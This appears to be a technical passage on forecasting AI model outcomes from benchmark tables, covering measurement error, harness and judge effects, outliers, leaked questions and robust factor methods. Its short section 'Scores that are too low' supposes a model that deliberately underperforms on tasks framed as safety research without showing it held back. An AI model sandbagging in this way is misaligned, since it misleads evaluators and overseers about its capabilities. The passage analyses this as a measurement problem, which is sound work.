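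Grouping by developer would not have solved this, because all ten of that model's nearest neighbors came from uploaders other than Meta. A forecaster should first group models that share a base model, then merge groups from the same developer, and hold out one merged group at a time. Standardization, screening and the choice of k must not use the held-out group. In the vision-language leaderboard that Ok and colleagues used, 178 of the 231 models in one analysis appeared from their names to have at least one relative, so the choice of split could affect most of the table.

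Families also reduce the amount of information in the training data. Suppose 84 models form 14 families of six, and two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.9 both in factor A and in the target. The chance correlation between A and the target is then as large as with

84 / (1 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 17

independent models. For the ten-indicator example, this means that 84 related models would give a one-component PLS forecast about as poor as the one from 20 unrelated models.

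Holding out whole families gives a noisier estimate of the error, since 14 families provide only 14 roughly independent tests. It also measures how well the method forecasts for a developer it has not seen before, which may overstate the error for the next model from a known developer. Holding out the latest models is a better test for that case.

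## Measurement error in scores and targets

Holding out the right models does not correct errors in the scores. Measurement error is the difference between a recorded score and the score that unlimited testing under fixed conditions would give. Error in the indicators has three main sources: a benchmark has a finite number of questions, a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and evaluators use different test set-ups. The target can have all of these errors too.

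### Questions and reruns

If a model has a true accuracy of p and answers N randomly chosen questions once each, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

At 50% accuracy, this is 9.1 percentage points for 30 questions, 5 points for 100 and 1.6 points for 1,000.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits this error into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. A simple distribution that fits Wang's data well implies the two have equal variance. For 100 questions at 50% accuracy, each then has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Averaging four runs halves the prediction noise but does not change the data noise, so the total standard deviation only falls from 5 points to 4.

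Data noise does less harm in a table of scores than this suggests. When all the models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score by a similar amount, and standardizing the column removes the shift. Wang gives the example of two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. The standard error of the difference between them is 6 points if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions and 4 points if it accounts for this. Also averaging many runs reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Reruns can therefore help a forecaster more than the total error suggests.

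Very small tests are unreliable even when the questions stay the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that rerunning the same model in the same configuration on the same 15 tasks changed its score from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

### Different set-ups for the same benchmark

Scores on agent benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its outputs into actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

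ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups for the previous version of the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Across six levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. The set-up therefore changed both the level and the spread of the scores, and scores all close to 100% are almost useless as an indicator.

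Both results are correct, but mixing them in one column creates a large error. If half the models get a 30-point boost from their set-up, the mixing adds error with a standard deviation of 15 points, about the same as the sampling error of an 11-question test at 50% accuracy.

Large gaps also occur on other benchmarks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 points for a single model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 to nearly 48 points for three models on a small coding benchmark. These are among the largest gaps, and the typical effect is smaller. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which changing the harness could move a score by more than 5 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a rerun. Their table of public scores mixes set-ups.

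If every model uses the same harness, any effect that is the same for all of them cancels out, but error remains because some models suit the harness better than others. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, to estimate that this remaining error has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The next table adds this error to the sampling error at 50% accuracy.

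| Questions | Sampling error (points) | With a set-up error of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The benchmark's published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion from 22 agent benchmarks. They measure reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from the differences of interest. For ranking models on one benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, it is

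σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)).

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_IM comes from different models being better at different tasks, σ²_MA comes from different models suiting different scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining noise. Adding tasks does not reduce σ²_MA/n_a. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

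Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. The second range is quite uncertain because many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Which range matters depends on the target. How well a model suits a particular scaffold is useful information if the target is the performance of a product with that scaffold, but it is mostly error if people will use the model with many different scaffolds.

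### Attenuation

Noise in an indicator flattens its relationship with the target, an effect called attenuation. Suppose the recorded score is x = s + e, where s is the true score and the error e is unrelated to s and to the target y. The slope from regressing y on s would be β = cov(s, y) / var(s). The error does not change the covariance with y, but it increases the variance of the indicator, so the slope on x is

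cov(s, y) / (var(s) + var(e)) = β × ρ, where ρ = var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)).

The factor ρ is the reliability of the score, and R-squared shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the effect when the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, the true slope is 0.5, and the true score would give an R-squared of 0.49. The calculation counts the full binomial error as noise, as if each model had answered a different set of questions.

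| Questions | Reliability | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Reliability also depends on how much the models' true scores vary. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the 100-question test has a reliability of 0.26.

The flatter slope is the right one for forecasting from scores as noisy as those used to fit it, because an unusually high score is probably partly luck. That slope is too flat for a new model that took a much longer version of the test. A forecaster should therefore correct the slope for attenuation only when the new score is more precise than the old ones.

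Factors reduce attenuation by averaging several indicators. If m indicators each have loading a on a factor with variance 1, and independent noise with variance ψ, their average has reliability

m a² / (m a² + ψ).

In the ten-indicator example, a is 0.8 and ψ is 0.36. One indicator of B has a reliability of 0.64 and gives an R-squared of 0.31 for the target. Two indicators raise the R-squared to 0.38, and eight would raise it to 0.46, close to the limit of 0.49 if B were measured without error.

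Hardy and colleagues project a similar benefit for agent benchmarks. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of task from about 0.44 to 0.75. Kearns argues that many separate measurements should improve estimates of a capability by the law of large numbers, but this requires the errors to be independent. If all nine benchmarks use one scaffold that suits a particular model, averaging the scores does not remove that model's advantage.

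### Giving precise scores more weight

The best weight for an indicator in the E-step is its loading divided by its noise variance, but a model with isotropic noise uses the same variance for a 30-question test and a 1,000-question test. Suppose both tests measure the same skill, again with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and sampling is the only source of error. On the percentage scale, the two loadings are equal and the noise variances are 83.3 and 2.5, so the long test should get 33 times as much weight.

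PTFA would get this badly wrong. Without a target, its one-factor fit to two standardized columns always gives them equal loadings, because their first principal component does. The next table shows the reliability of the resulting factor estimate. In the second row, each test also measures its own separate skill, with variance 40 (standard deviation 6.3 points).

| Source of noise | Long test alone | Both tests, isotropic noise | Both tests, correct weights |
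|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Sampling and test-specific skills | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

When sampling is the only source of noise, a model that assumes isotropic noise does worse with the short test than without it. But when the tests also differ in content, the short test adds information, and assuming isotropic noise worsens the result by only 0.03. The second case is more realistic, so unequal numbers of questions alone are not a strong reason to reject PTFA.

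Estimating a separate noise variance for every benchmark takes data and can lead to improper solutions. It is easier to use what is already known about the errors. Let sᵢⱼ be the known standard error of model i's score on benchmark j, in the units of the standardized column. The noise variance of that score can then be

vᵢⱼ = ψ + sᵢⱼ²,

where ψ is a single variance, estimated from the data, for everything that the standard errors leave out. The exact E-step for incomplete rows needs only one change, which is to replace σx² with vᵢⱼ. The loading update becomes a weighted regression:

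pⱼ = [Σᵢ (Ωᵢ + mᵢmᵢᵀ)/vᵢⱼ]⁻¹ Σᵢ mᵢxᵢⱼ/vᵢⱼ.

The update for ψ no longer has a simple formula, but finding it requires only a search over one number. The known errors also keep every score's noise variance above zero.

The binomial formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers all 30 questions correctly, which would give the score far too much weight. Adding one correct and one incorrect answer before estimating the accuracy p gives a more sensible 3.2 points. If the scores are on the logit scale, as in BenchPress, the standard error is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)). For 100 questions, this is 0.20 at 50% accuracy and 0.46 at 95%, so scores near 100% are less precise on this scale, although they are more precise in percentage points.

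The known standard errors usually leave out error from the evaluation set-up. In two applications, Messing found that standard errors ignoring the choice of prompt and judge were 53% to 70% too small. A forecaster can add a set-up variance to vᵢⱼ, preferably estimated by testing a few models under several set-ups.

### Noise in the target

Even perfect factors cannot predict random error in the target. If the recorded target is the true outcome plus independent error, and ρ_y is its reliability, then

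R-squared for the recorded target = ρ_y × R-squared for the true outcome.

Suppose researchers measure each model's success rate on 50 real tasks, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so ρ_y is 100/150 = 0.67. A forecaster who knew every model's true success rate would have an R-squared of 0.67. A forecaster whose factors account for 49% of the variance in the true rates would have an R-squared of 0.33. Dividing 0.33 by 0.67 recovers the 0.49, which is a fairer measure of the forecasts if the true rate is what matters.

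This kind of noise makes the slopes harder to estimate but does not flatten them, since the target is not a predictor. An indicator that correlates at 0.56 with the true outcome correlates at only 0.46 with the recorded one, and the weaker correlation is harder to distinguish from chance.

Testing each model on more tasks would raise the ceiling, but it is not always the best use of a budget. With 4,000 trials, researchers could test 80 models on 50 tasks each or 20 models on 200 tasks each. The second plan has a higher ceiling, 0.89. But the variance of an estimated slope is roughly proportional to the target's unexplained variance divided by the number of models. In the example where factors account for 49% of the true variance, this ratio is (51 + 50)/80 = 1.3 for the first plan and (51 + 12.5)/20 = 3.2 for the second. If enough models are available, testing more of them is the better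 way to learn the forecasting relationship.

### Errors shared by indicators and target

Measurement errors that the indicators share with the target can make bad forecasts look good, whereas independent errors make forecasts worse and also make them look worse. Shared errors most likely come from using the same test set-up or the same judge for both, and the judge is often a language model that grades other models' answers.

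Suppose the same judge scores four benchmarks and the target. Each benchmark score and the recorded target equal 0.7B + 0.4J plus independent noise with variance 0.35, where B is a skill and J is the judge's tendency to favor some AI models for reasons unrelated to quality, such as writing style. B and J are independent and have variance 1. The true outcome is the recorded target without the J term. The next table compares this case with one where the benchmarks and the target each have their own judge, with errors of the same size.

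| Benchmarks | Judges | R-squared for the recorded target | R-squared for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Shared | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 100 | Separate | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 100 | Shared | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Using the same judge for the scores and the target makes forecasts less accurate, even though their measured accuracy rises. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the same judge also graded the held-out models. Averaging over a hundred benchmarks would not help either, because it removes only the noise that is independent across benchmarks.

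PTFA cannot detect the shared error here either. Every pair of columns has a covariance of 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65, which a single skill with a loading of 0.81 on every column would also produce. PTFA therefore fits perfectly with one factor that mixes the skill and the judge's taste. PLS and PCR would use the same mixture.

There is good evidence that judges make consistent errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied language models that grade essays. For nine of the twelve judges, a single rating met a common standard for reliability, but the ratings were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. Asking the same judge again "sharpens a biased estimate". In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings. In its default setting, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance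 in benchmark results to such differences.

These two percentages overstate the danger for forecasting, because a judge who is equally strict with every model shifts the whole column of scores, and standardizing removes that shift. The harm comes from a judge being stricter with some models than with others. Messing found that another 16.7% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Some of this disagreement may come from judges favoring particular models, but the analysis does not isolate that part.

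The safest remedy is to grade the target independently, for example with human graders or an automatic test of whether the task succeeded. Suppose a different judge, with an error of the same size, grades the target in the four-benchmark example. The R-squared for the recorded target falls from 0.57 to 0.33, while the R-squared for the true outcome rises from 0.35 to 0.39. The forecasts improve only a little because the benchmark scores still contain the first judge's error, but their measured accuracy is no longer inflated.

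If regrading every outcome is too expensive, a forecaster can add a factor that affects only the columns the shared judge graded, including the target, and leave its contribution out of the forecasts. This requires other benchmarks that measure the same skill without that judge, to separate the skill from the judge's taste. With 20 outcomes, the estimated effect of the judge's taste on the target would be very imprecise, and regrading even a small random sample of the outcomes would be a useful check.

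## Outliers and contaminated scores

Ordinary measurement noise partly cancels when a factor averages many scores. A contaminated score is one shifted by something other than the ability it should measure, such as a typing error that turns 85 into 8.5 or training the model on the test questions. Its error can be far larger than ordinary noise, and in a table with few rows, one such score can change which factor PLS finds.

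### How one row redirects PLS

PLS computes its weights from covariances, and each covariance is an average of products. With 20 rows, a single row 5 standard deviations above the mean in both an indicator and the target adds 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 to their covariance. This is more than twice the genuine covariance of 0.56 between each B indicator and the target in the ten-indicator example.

Standardizing the columns with the bad row included hides part of the problem, because the row inflates both standard deviations and so is only 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the indicator and the target are otherwise unrelated, the row raises their correlation from 0 to 0.56. The larger spread of the target also lowers its correlation with each B indicator from 0.56 to 0.37, so the useless indicator gets more weight than the useful ones.

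The next table shows how this affects PLS with one component, assuming that the other 19 rows have exactly the right covariances and that the bad row has average scores on everything not mentioned.

| Bad row among the 20 | R-squared in the fitted rows | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Extreme in one A indicator and the target | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Extreme in all eight A indicators and the target | 0.43 | 1.17 |

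In the last case the forecasts are worse than guessing the mean, although the fit to the available rows is better. A second component reduces the error, as it did with chance correlations, but only to 0.91.

The harm an outlier does depends on where it lies. Hubert and Vanden Branden (2003), in *Robust Methods for Partial Least Squares Regression*, distinguish three kinds. A vertical outlier has ordinary indicators but an extreme target. A good leverage point has extreme indicators and a target where the regression line predicts, while a bad leverage point has extreme indicators and a target that does not fit them. In their simulations, bad leverage points damaged every part of the PLS model, while vertical outliers mostly shifted the intercept.

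### Expectation-maximization with normal noise

PTFA has the same weakness. Its loading update, XᵀM V⁻¹, sums over all rows with equal weight, and the factor estimates in M are weighted sums of the scores, so a row that is five times as extreme contributes 25 times as much. Under a normal distribution, a row's log-likelihood falls with its squared distance from its expected value under the model, so shifting a factor towards one distant row can improve the fit a lot. In the example with eight extreme A indicators, a two-factor PTFA would have an error close to the 0.91 of two-component PLS.

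Herculano and Montoya-Blandón simulated heavy-tailed noise in the indicators, using a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This would put about six of the 2,000 values more than 5 standard deviations from zero. But these extremes were independent of each other and of the noise in the targets, so their products with the target averaged out over 200 rows. The simulation therefore didn't test bad rows, which are harmful because the errors within them are correlated.

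Their theoretical argument has the same limit. It allows noise that is not normal, provided the noise averages to zero given the factors, but the errors in wrong values may not. El Bouhaddani and colleagues also report that their estimates seem robust to departures from normality, but this concerns the shape of the noise. The "contamination rates" and "corruption levels" in the PTFA paper are easy to misread, because they refer to the percentage of entries deleted at random. The algorithm can identify these missing entries, but not which recorded entries are wrong.

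### Giving suspicious rows less weight

Partial robust M-regression, which Serneels and colleagues introduced in 2005, is a widely used remedy. It runs PLS on weighted rows and recomputes the weights until the coefficients settle. Hoffmann, Serneels and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse partial robust M regression*, describe the method and add a version that drops useless indicators. The squared weight of row i is

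ωᵢ² = ω_R(residual / robust spread) × ω_T(distance of the component scores from their center / median distance).

The robust spread is based on the median absolute residual, which a few extreme values barely affect. With the function that Hoffmann and colleagues prefer, ω_R is 1 for residuals up to 1.64 robust standard deviations, falls to about 0.34 at 2.5, and is 0 beyond 3.09. The starting weights also have to be robust, because bad rows can pull an ordinary PLS fit so close to themselves that their residuals look normal.

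Hoffmann and colleagues tested the methods on simulated tables with 60 rows and six useful indicators. They made the targets of some rows far too high and also gave half of those rows wrong indicators. Ordinary PLS forecasts got worse with as few as 3% bad rows (two of the 60). Forecasts from the robust versions hardly changed until about 33% of the rows were bad.

The outliers also made sparse PLS much worse at selecting indicators. Without outliers, it correctly dropped 98% of the 200 useless indicators. With 10% outliers, it dropped only 36%, while the robust sparse version still dropped 94%.

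A separate test replaced the normal noise in the target with heavier-tailed noise and had no planted outliers. These are the mean squared errors of the coefficients.

| Method | Normal noise | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | Laplace, larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 2.72 |
| Partial robust M-regression | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.31 |
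| Sparse PLS | 0.60 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 2.94 |
| Sparse and robust | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 2.43 |

Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the kind PTFA's simulation used in the indicators, raised the error of ordinary PLS by only 12%, so good performance under such noise is weak evidence that a method can handle bad rows. The table also shows that on clean data, making PLS robust raises the error by 5% for the ordinary version and 47% for the sparse one.

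Results on real data were mixed. For 58 polymer samples with seven indicators, partial robust M-regression had a slightly higher error than PLS. For predicting the level of a protein in 59 cancer cell lines from 5,571 gene measurements, its error was 1.72, compared with 3.22 for PLS and 1.24 for the sparse robust version. These errors leave out the worst 15% of predictions for each method. That is sensible if the data in those rows are wrong, but otherwise it hides how poorly a method predicts unusual rows.

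### Robust SIMPLS

Hubert and Vanden Branden instead replace the covariances with robust estimates. Their method, RSIMPLS, selects the rows that are least outlying when projected in many directions and uses them to estimate a joint covariance matrix of the indicators and targets. It then computes the weights as in SIMPLS and fits a robust regression.

In simulations with 1,000 datasets for each setting, replacing 10% of the rows with outliers increased the errors of SIMPLS considerably but changed those of RSIMPLS little. Results with 20% outliers were similar. On clean data, SIMPLS usually estimated the slopes better than RSIMPLS.

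They also predicted the fat content of 45 fish, seven of them known to be unusual, from light measurements at nine wavelengths. The typical prediction error was 0.51 for RSIMPLS and 0.82 for SIMPLS, but they measured both errors on the 33 fish that RSIMPLS classified as regular, which biases the comparison in its favor. The more useful result may be that two bad leverage points looked like good ones under SIMPLS, because they had pulled its regression line towards them. Looking for large residuals after an ordinary fit is therefore an unreliable way to find bad rows.

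RSIMPLS requires a minimum number of good rows. With 20 rows, one target and default settings, that minimum is 16, so it can handle at most four bad rows. Both RSIMPLS and the standard form of partial robust M-regression need a complete table, so they are awkward to use when 77% of the benchmark scores are missing.

### Student-t and Laplace versions of PPLS

The Student-t version of PPLS handles outliers by giving each row a hidden number uᵢ and dividing that row's covariance matrix by it. Most rows have uᵢ near 1. A small uᵢ enlarges the covariance, so the row can lie far from the rest without being very improbable. If uᵢ has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape v/2, the rows follow a multivariate Student-t distribution with v degrees of freedom. *A Robust Probabilistic Approach to Stochastic Subspace Identification* (2023) describes this construction for a probabilistic version of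 CCA, which Archambeau, Delannay and Verleysen proposed in 2006.

Let zᵢ hold the indicators and targets of row i, let d = p + q be their number, and let Dᵢ = zᵢᵀC⁻¹zᵢ be the squared distance of the row from the center, where C is the model's covariance matrix. Given the data, uᵢ again has a gamma distribution, with shape (v + d)/2 and rate (v + Dᵢ)/2. The E-step therefore gives the row the weight

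uᵢ = (v + d) / (v + Dᵢ).

For a typical row, Dᵢ is about d and the weight is about 1. The formula for the factor estimates mᵢ does not change, but the loading update becomes

P = [Σᵢ uᵢxᵢmᵢᵀ] [Σᵢ (Ω + uᵢmᵢmᵢᵀ)]⁻¹.

With missing scores, d and Dᵢ cover only the recorded ones.

With the correct C, the row with eight extreme A indicators and an extreme target has a squared distance of 77. With v = 4 and d = 11, its weight is 15/81 = 0.19, so it adds 0.23 to each false covariance instead of 1.25. If the row were more extreme, its weight would fall as fast as the products grew, so its contribution could never exceed 0.24, which is about as large as the chance correlations expected with 20 rows.

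The starting point matters here too. If C is initially the ordinary covariance matrix of all 20 rows, the bad row has already inflated it. That row's squared distance is therefore only 15, and its first weight is 0.79, so it is barely downweighted. Starting from the result of a robust method is safer.

A multivariate Laplace distribution also has heavier tails than the normal. But for very distant rows, the weight falls only in proportion to 1/√Dᵢ, so a bad row's contribution to a covariance still grows with distance, though more slowly than under the normal. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón cite a robust PPLS from 2018 and a Laplace version from 2021 as related extensions, but they include neither in their comparisons.

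All these methods protect the loadings but don't correct the new row's scores. If a developer has inflated a new model's scores on both B benchmarks by 1 standard deviation, the forecast is still 0.68 standard deviations too high, even if the training data are clean. The Student-t model widens the forecast interval when the new row looks unusual, but an inflated score often looks like good performance, so the interval may not widen.

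### Bad cells

Row weights work when a few rows are bad and the rest are clean. Errors in a table of benchmark scores are more likely to affect single cells, since a model can have one leaked benchmark and thirty honest ones. If each cell has an independent 5% chance of being bad, the chance that a row with 40 indicators has at least one bad cell is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

87% of the rows are contaminated, far more than the roughly 33% at which the robust methods above began to fail. Clean rows would be a majority only if fewer than 1.7% of the cells were bad. Dropping the contaminated rows would also discard about 38 good scores for every two bad ones.

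In a wide table, a row weight may do little to limit the effect of one bad score. Suppose one of 133 scores is wrong by 5 standard deviations and its noise variance is 0.36. The error adds about 25/0.36 = 69 to the row's squared distance, which is normally about 134. With v = 4, the row's weight falls only to 0.67, and the bad score still gets the same weight as the good ones.

Cellwise methods judge each score separately. DetectDeviatingCells (DDC), for example, predicts every cell from correlated columns, then flags and replaces cells that are far from their predictions. *Cellwise Robust M Regression* (2019) compares regressions on tables of 400 rows, raising the share of contaminated rows from 0 to 50% and altering 10% of the cells in each contaminated row. Least squares was the most accurate with no contamination, but its bias grew quickly as contamination increased. Regressions on DDC-cleaned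 data were almost unaffected by the amount of contamination, but their bias was comparatively large when there was little to clean, because replacing cells itself introduces bias.

*Robust Partial Least Squares Using Low Rank and Sparse Decomposition* (2024) separates the table into a part that a few factors explain and a part that is zero in most cells. It minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors, in both the indicators and the targets. An error of 5 then counts 5 times as much as an error of 1, instead of 25 times, so large errors affect the fit less. The method then regresses the targets on the cleaned factors.

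PTFA could get a similar benefit from a Student-t distribution for the noise in each cell. The weight of a cell would be approximately

(v + 1) / (v + squared residual / σx²).

The bad score above gets a weight of 5/73 ≈ 0.07, while the other 132 scores keep weights near 1. The exact E-step for incomplete tables stays the same except that each score's noise variance is divided by its weight. A weight of zero is the same as treating the score as missing.

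A cellwise method can find an error only if the other scores predict what the cell should have been. If x₉ is very high and x₁₀ is average, one of them may well be wrong, but no other indicator measures B, so we can't tell which from the scores. The table compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos has more overlap between indicators, but the BenchPress prediction intervals are so wide that an inflated score would typically have to be about 13 points too high to stand out clearly.

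### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions can get into training data by accident, when they appear on web pages that developers collect, or because someone put them there. Suppose a share L of the questions has leaked and a model answers all of those correctly. If its true accuracy is a, its expected score is

L + (1 − L)a.

If 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked and models answer all of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 65%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 93%. The weaker model gains 15 points and the stronger one gains 3, so a leak also makes models look more alike.

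If every model benefits from the same leak, the recorded scores are a linear function of the true ones. Standardizing the column then removes the inflation, although noise is larger relative to the reduced spread of the scores. The problem is harder when only some models have seen the questions.

Suppose that contamination adds 15 points to the scores of 14 of 20 models on the same eight benchmarks, and that true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The median score on each benchmark rises with the majority, and the six uncontaminated models are on average 1.5 standard deviations below the others. A robust method would not detect a gap that small. It would detect a gap of 40 points, but it would treat the uncontaminated models as the outliers. Robust methods assume that most of the data are right, so they can only find errors that the majority does not share.

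The leak also creates correlation between the benchmarks, because the same models gain on all eight. In this example, exposure to the questions adds a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 15² ≈ 47 to each column, compared with 100 from true differences between models. PTFA would fit exposure as a factor. This need not bias forecasts of a clean target, though the additional nuisance factor takes more rows to estimate. But if the target is itself a leaked benchmark, exposure will predict it well, and cross-validation will show low error despite the contamination.

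Public scores may already show something like this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who relate the second factor in benchmark tables to task preparation, meaning how much a model was trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures. Such training can produce real skill and is not cheating, but a forecaster should not expect all of that skill to carry over to unfamiliar work.

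### Choosing what to publish

A developer can also inflate a score without changing the training data, by publishing only the best of many variants, as some have done on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the noise is 3.5 points, which is about what one run on 100 questions gives when all variants share the same questions. If the variants are equally good, the best score is too high by an average of 4 points with five variants, 6.5 with 20, and 8 with 50. All of these errors are well inside the BenchPress intervals. The calculation overstates the problem if the variants differ in ability and the developer releases the one that scored best, because part of its lead is then real.

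Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be optimistic compared with independent tests. Roughly four in five scores in their table come from developers' materials, which often cover competitors' models as well. When several sources report a score for the same model and benchmark, they keep the one from the release announcement and use an independent leaderboard only as a last resort. This keeps each model's configuration consistent, but any optimism is then shared by many rows, so robust methods cannot detect it. A forecaster could use the discarded duplicates to estimate the average gap between developers' scores and independent ones, and check whether it differs by developer.

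### Scores that are too low

A model could also score below its ability. Suppose it can complete 40% of a set of coding tasks but completes only 30% when the instructions present the tasks as safety research, and nothing in its answers shows that it held back.

A score of 30% instead of 40% would not look odd in most tables. Averaging would not easily remove the error, because other safety research benchmarks could be low for the same reason. An evaluator could test for the gap by giving the model equivalent tasks under two descriptions, but a forecaster cannot replace that experiment with statistics on one column of scores.

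Whether the lower score counts as contaminated depends on what is being forecast. The 30% is too low for forecasting what the model could do for someone who gets its full effort. But if the aim is to forecast how much safety research the model will complete in ordinary use, its reluctance also affects the outcome, and correcting for it would make the forecast worse.

### A breakthrough can look like an error

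The most capable new model is often the one people most want to forecast, and its scores may be far from those of all earlier models. If its outcome is as high as its scores imply, it is a good leverage point, because it widens the range of indicator values and so makes the slope easier to estimate.

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes a gasoline dataset in which six samples contained added alcohol, which changed their light spectra. Ordinary SIMPLS flagged only one of the six as unusual, while RSIMPLS flagged all six. But all six were good leverage points, meaning that their octane ratings still fitted the regression. Deleting every flagged row would have removed six correct observations.

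Robust methods differ in how they treat these rows. Partial robust M-regression multiplies two weights, so a row far enough from the center gets a weight of zero even if it fits perfectly. RSIMPLS may also exclude the row at first, but its last step can restore it if its target fits. The Student-t model only reduces the row's weight. In the ten-indicator example, if an AI model has a value of 4 on factor B, and both its B scores and its outcome exactly match the values implied by the loadings, its weight with v = 4 is about 0.60, compared with 0.19 for the bad row.

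The choice of error measure can cause the same problem. Leaving out the largest 15% of prediction errors, as Hoffmann and colleagues do, removes three of 20 models. If progress is fast, those three may well be the newest, and then the method that looks best will be the one that forecasts older models well.

A forecaster cannot tell good leverage from bad for a new model without a measured outcome, because the distinction depends on that outcome. The pattern of the model's scores gives some evidence, since a real gain in ability should raise scores on most benchmarks that measure it, including ones written after the model's training data were collected, while a leak raises scores only on the benchmarks that leaked. One or two relevant benchmarks are too few to show this pattern, so the forecaster has to test the model on new questions of the same kind. Fitting the forecast with and without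 the flagged models is also useful, because it shows how much the forecast depends on whether their scores are real.

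## From evaluation scores to forecasts of outcomes

Filling in a missing score for an existing model is much easier than forecasting results for a later model. The model's other scores show roughly what its factor values are, and models from the same period show how the missing benchmark depends on those factors. If a later model already has benchmark scores but no measured outcome, a forecaster can estimate its factors, but has to assume that the loadings have not changed. If the model does not exist yet, the forecaster also has to forecast its factors.

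Loadings can easily change. For example, if a benchmark score follows an S-shaped logistic curve in capability, the slope at score s is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. A straight line fitted to models that score about 50% would therefore be about five times too steep for models that score about 95%. The logit transform removes this problem if the curve is in fact logistic.

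Training priorities can also change the loadings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have sought gains. If coding scores once rose in step with general ability and now rise faster, forecasts that use the old loadings will overstate general improvement.

### Persistent factors

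The dynamic version of PTFA forecasts the factors with an autoregressive equation,

f_t = A f_{t−1} + v_t,

where t is the period, A is a k × k matrix of coefficients and v_t is noise. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón fix the covariance matrix of v_t in advance. This costs nothing, because rescaling the factors and the loadings to match leaves the fit unchanged. The E-step estimates the factors of all periods together, and the M-step regresses each period's factors on those of the period before:

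A = [Σ E(f_t f_{t−1}ᵀ)] [Σ E(f_{t−1} f_{t−1}ᵀ)]⁻¹.

(The paper prints the two matrices in the opposite order, which matters only with more than one factor.) The forecast h periods ahead is Aʰf_t. During fitting, the factor estimates for each period also use data from later periods, so a fair backtest requires refitting the model at every forecast date.

The equation has no constant, which suits standardized economic series that fluctuate around an average, but AI capabilities keep rising. Suppose a factor rises by one unit per quarter for 12 quarters, so that after centering it runs from −5.5 to 5.5. Regressing each value on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.95. PTFA would then forecast a decline to 0.95⁴ × 5.5 = 4.5 a year ahead, although the trend would take the factor to 9.5.

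The simplest repair is a random walk with drift, f_t = f_{t−1} + g + v_t, where g is the average change per period. With n periods, and v_t of variance 1, the forecast error h periods ahead has variance

h + h²/(n − 1).

The second term comes from not knowing the drift. With 12 quarters of data, the variance one year ahead is 5.5, of which this term contributes 1.5. Three years ahead, the variance is 25, and this term contributes more than half. The formula also assumes that the drift stays constant and that the past factors are known exactly.

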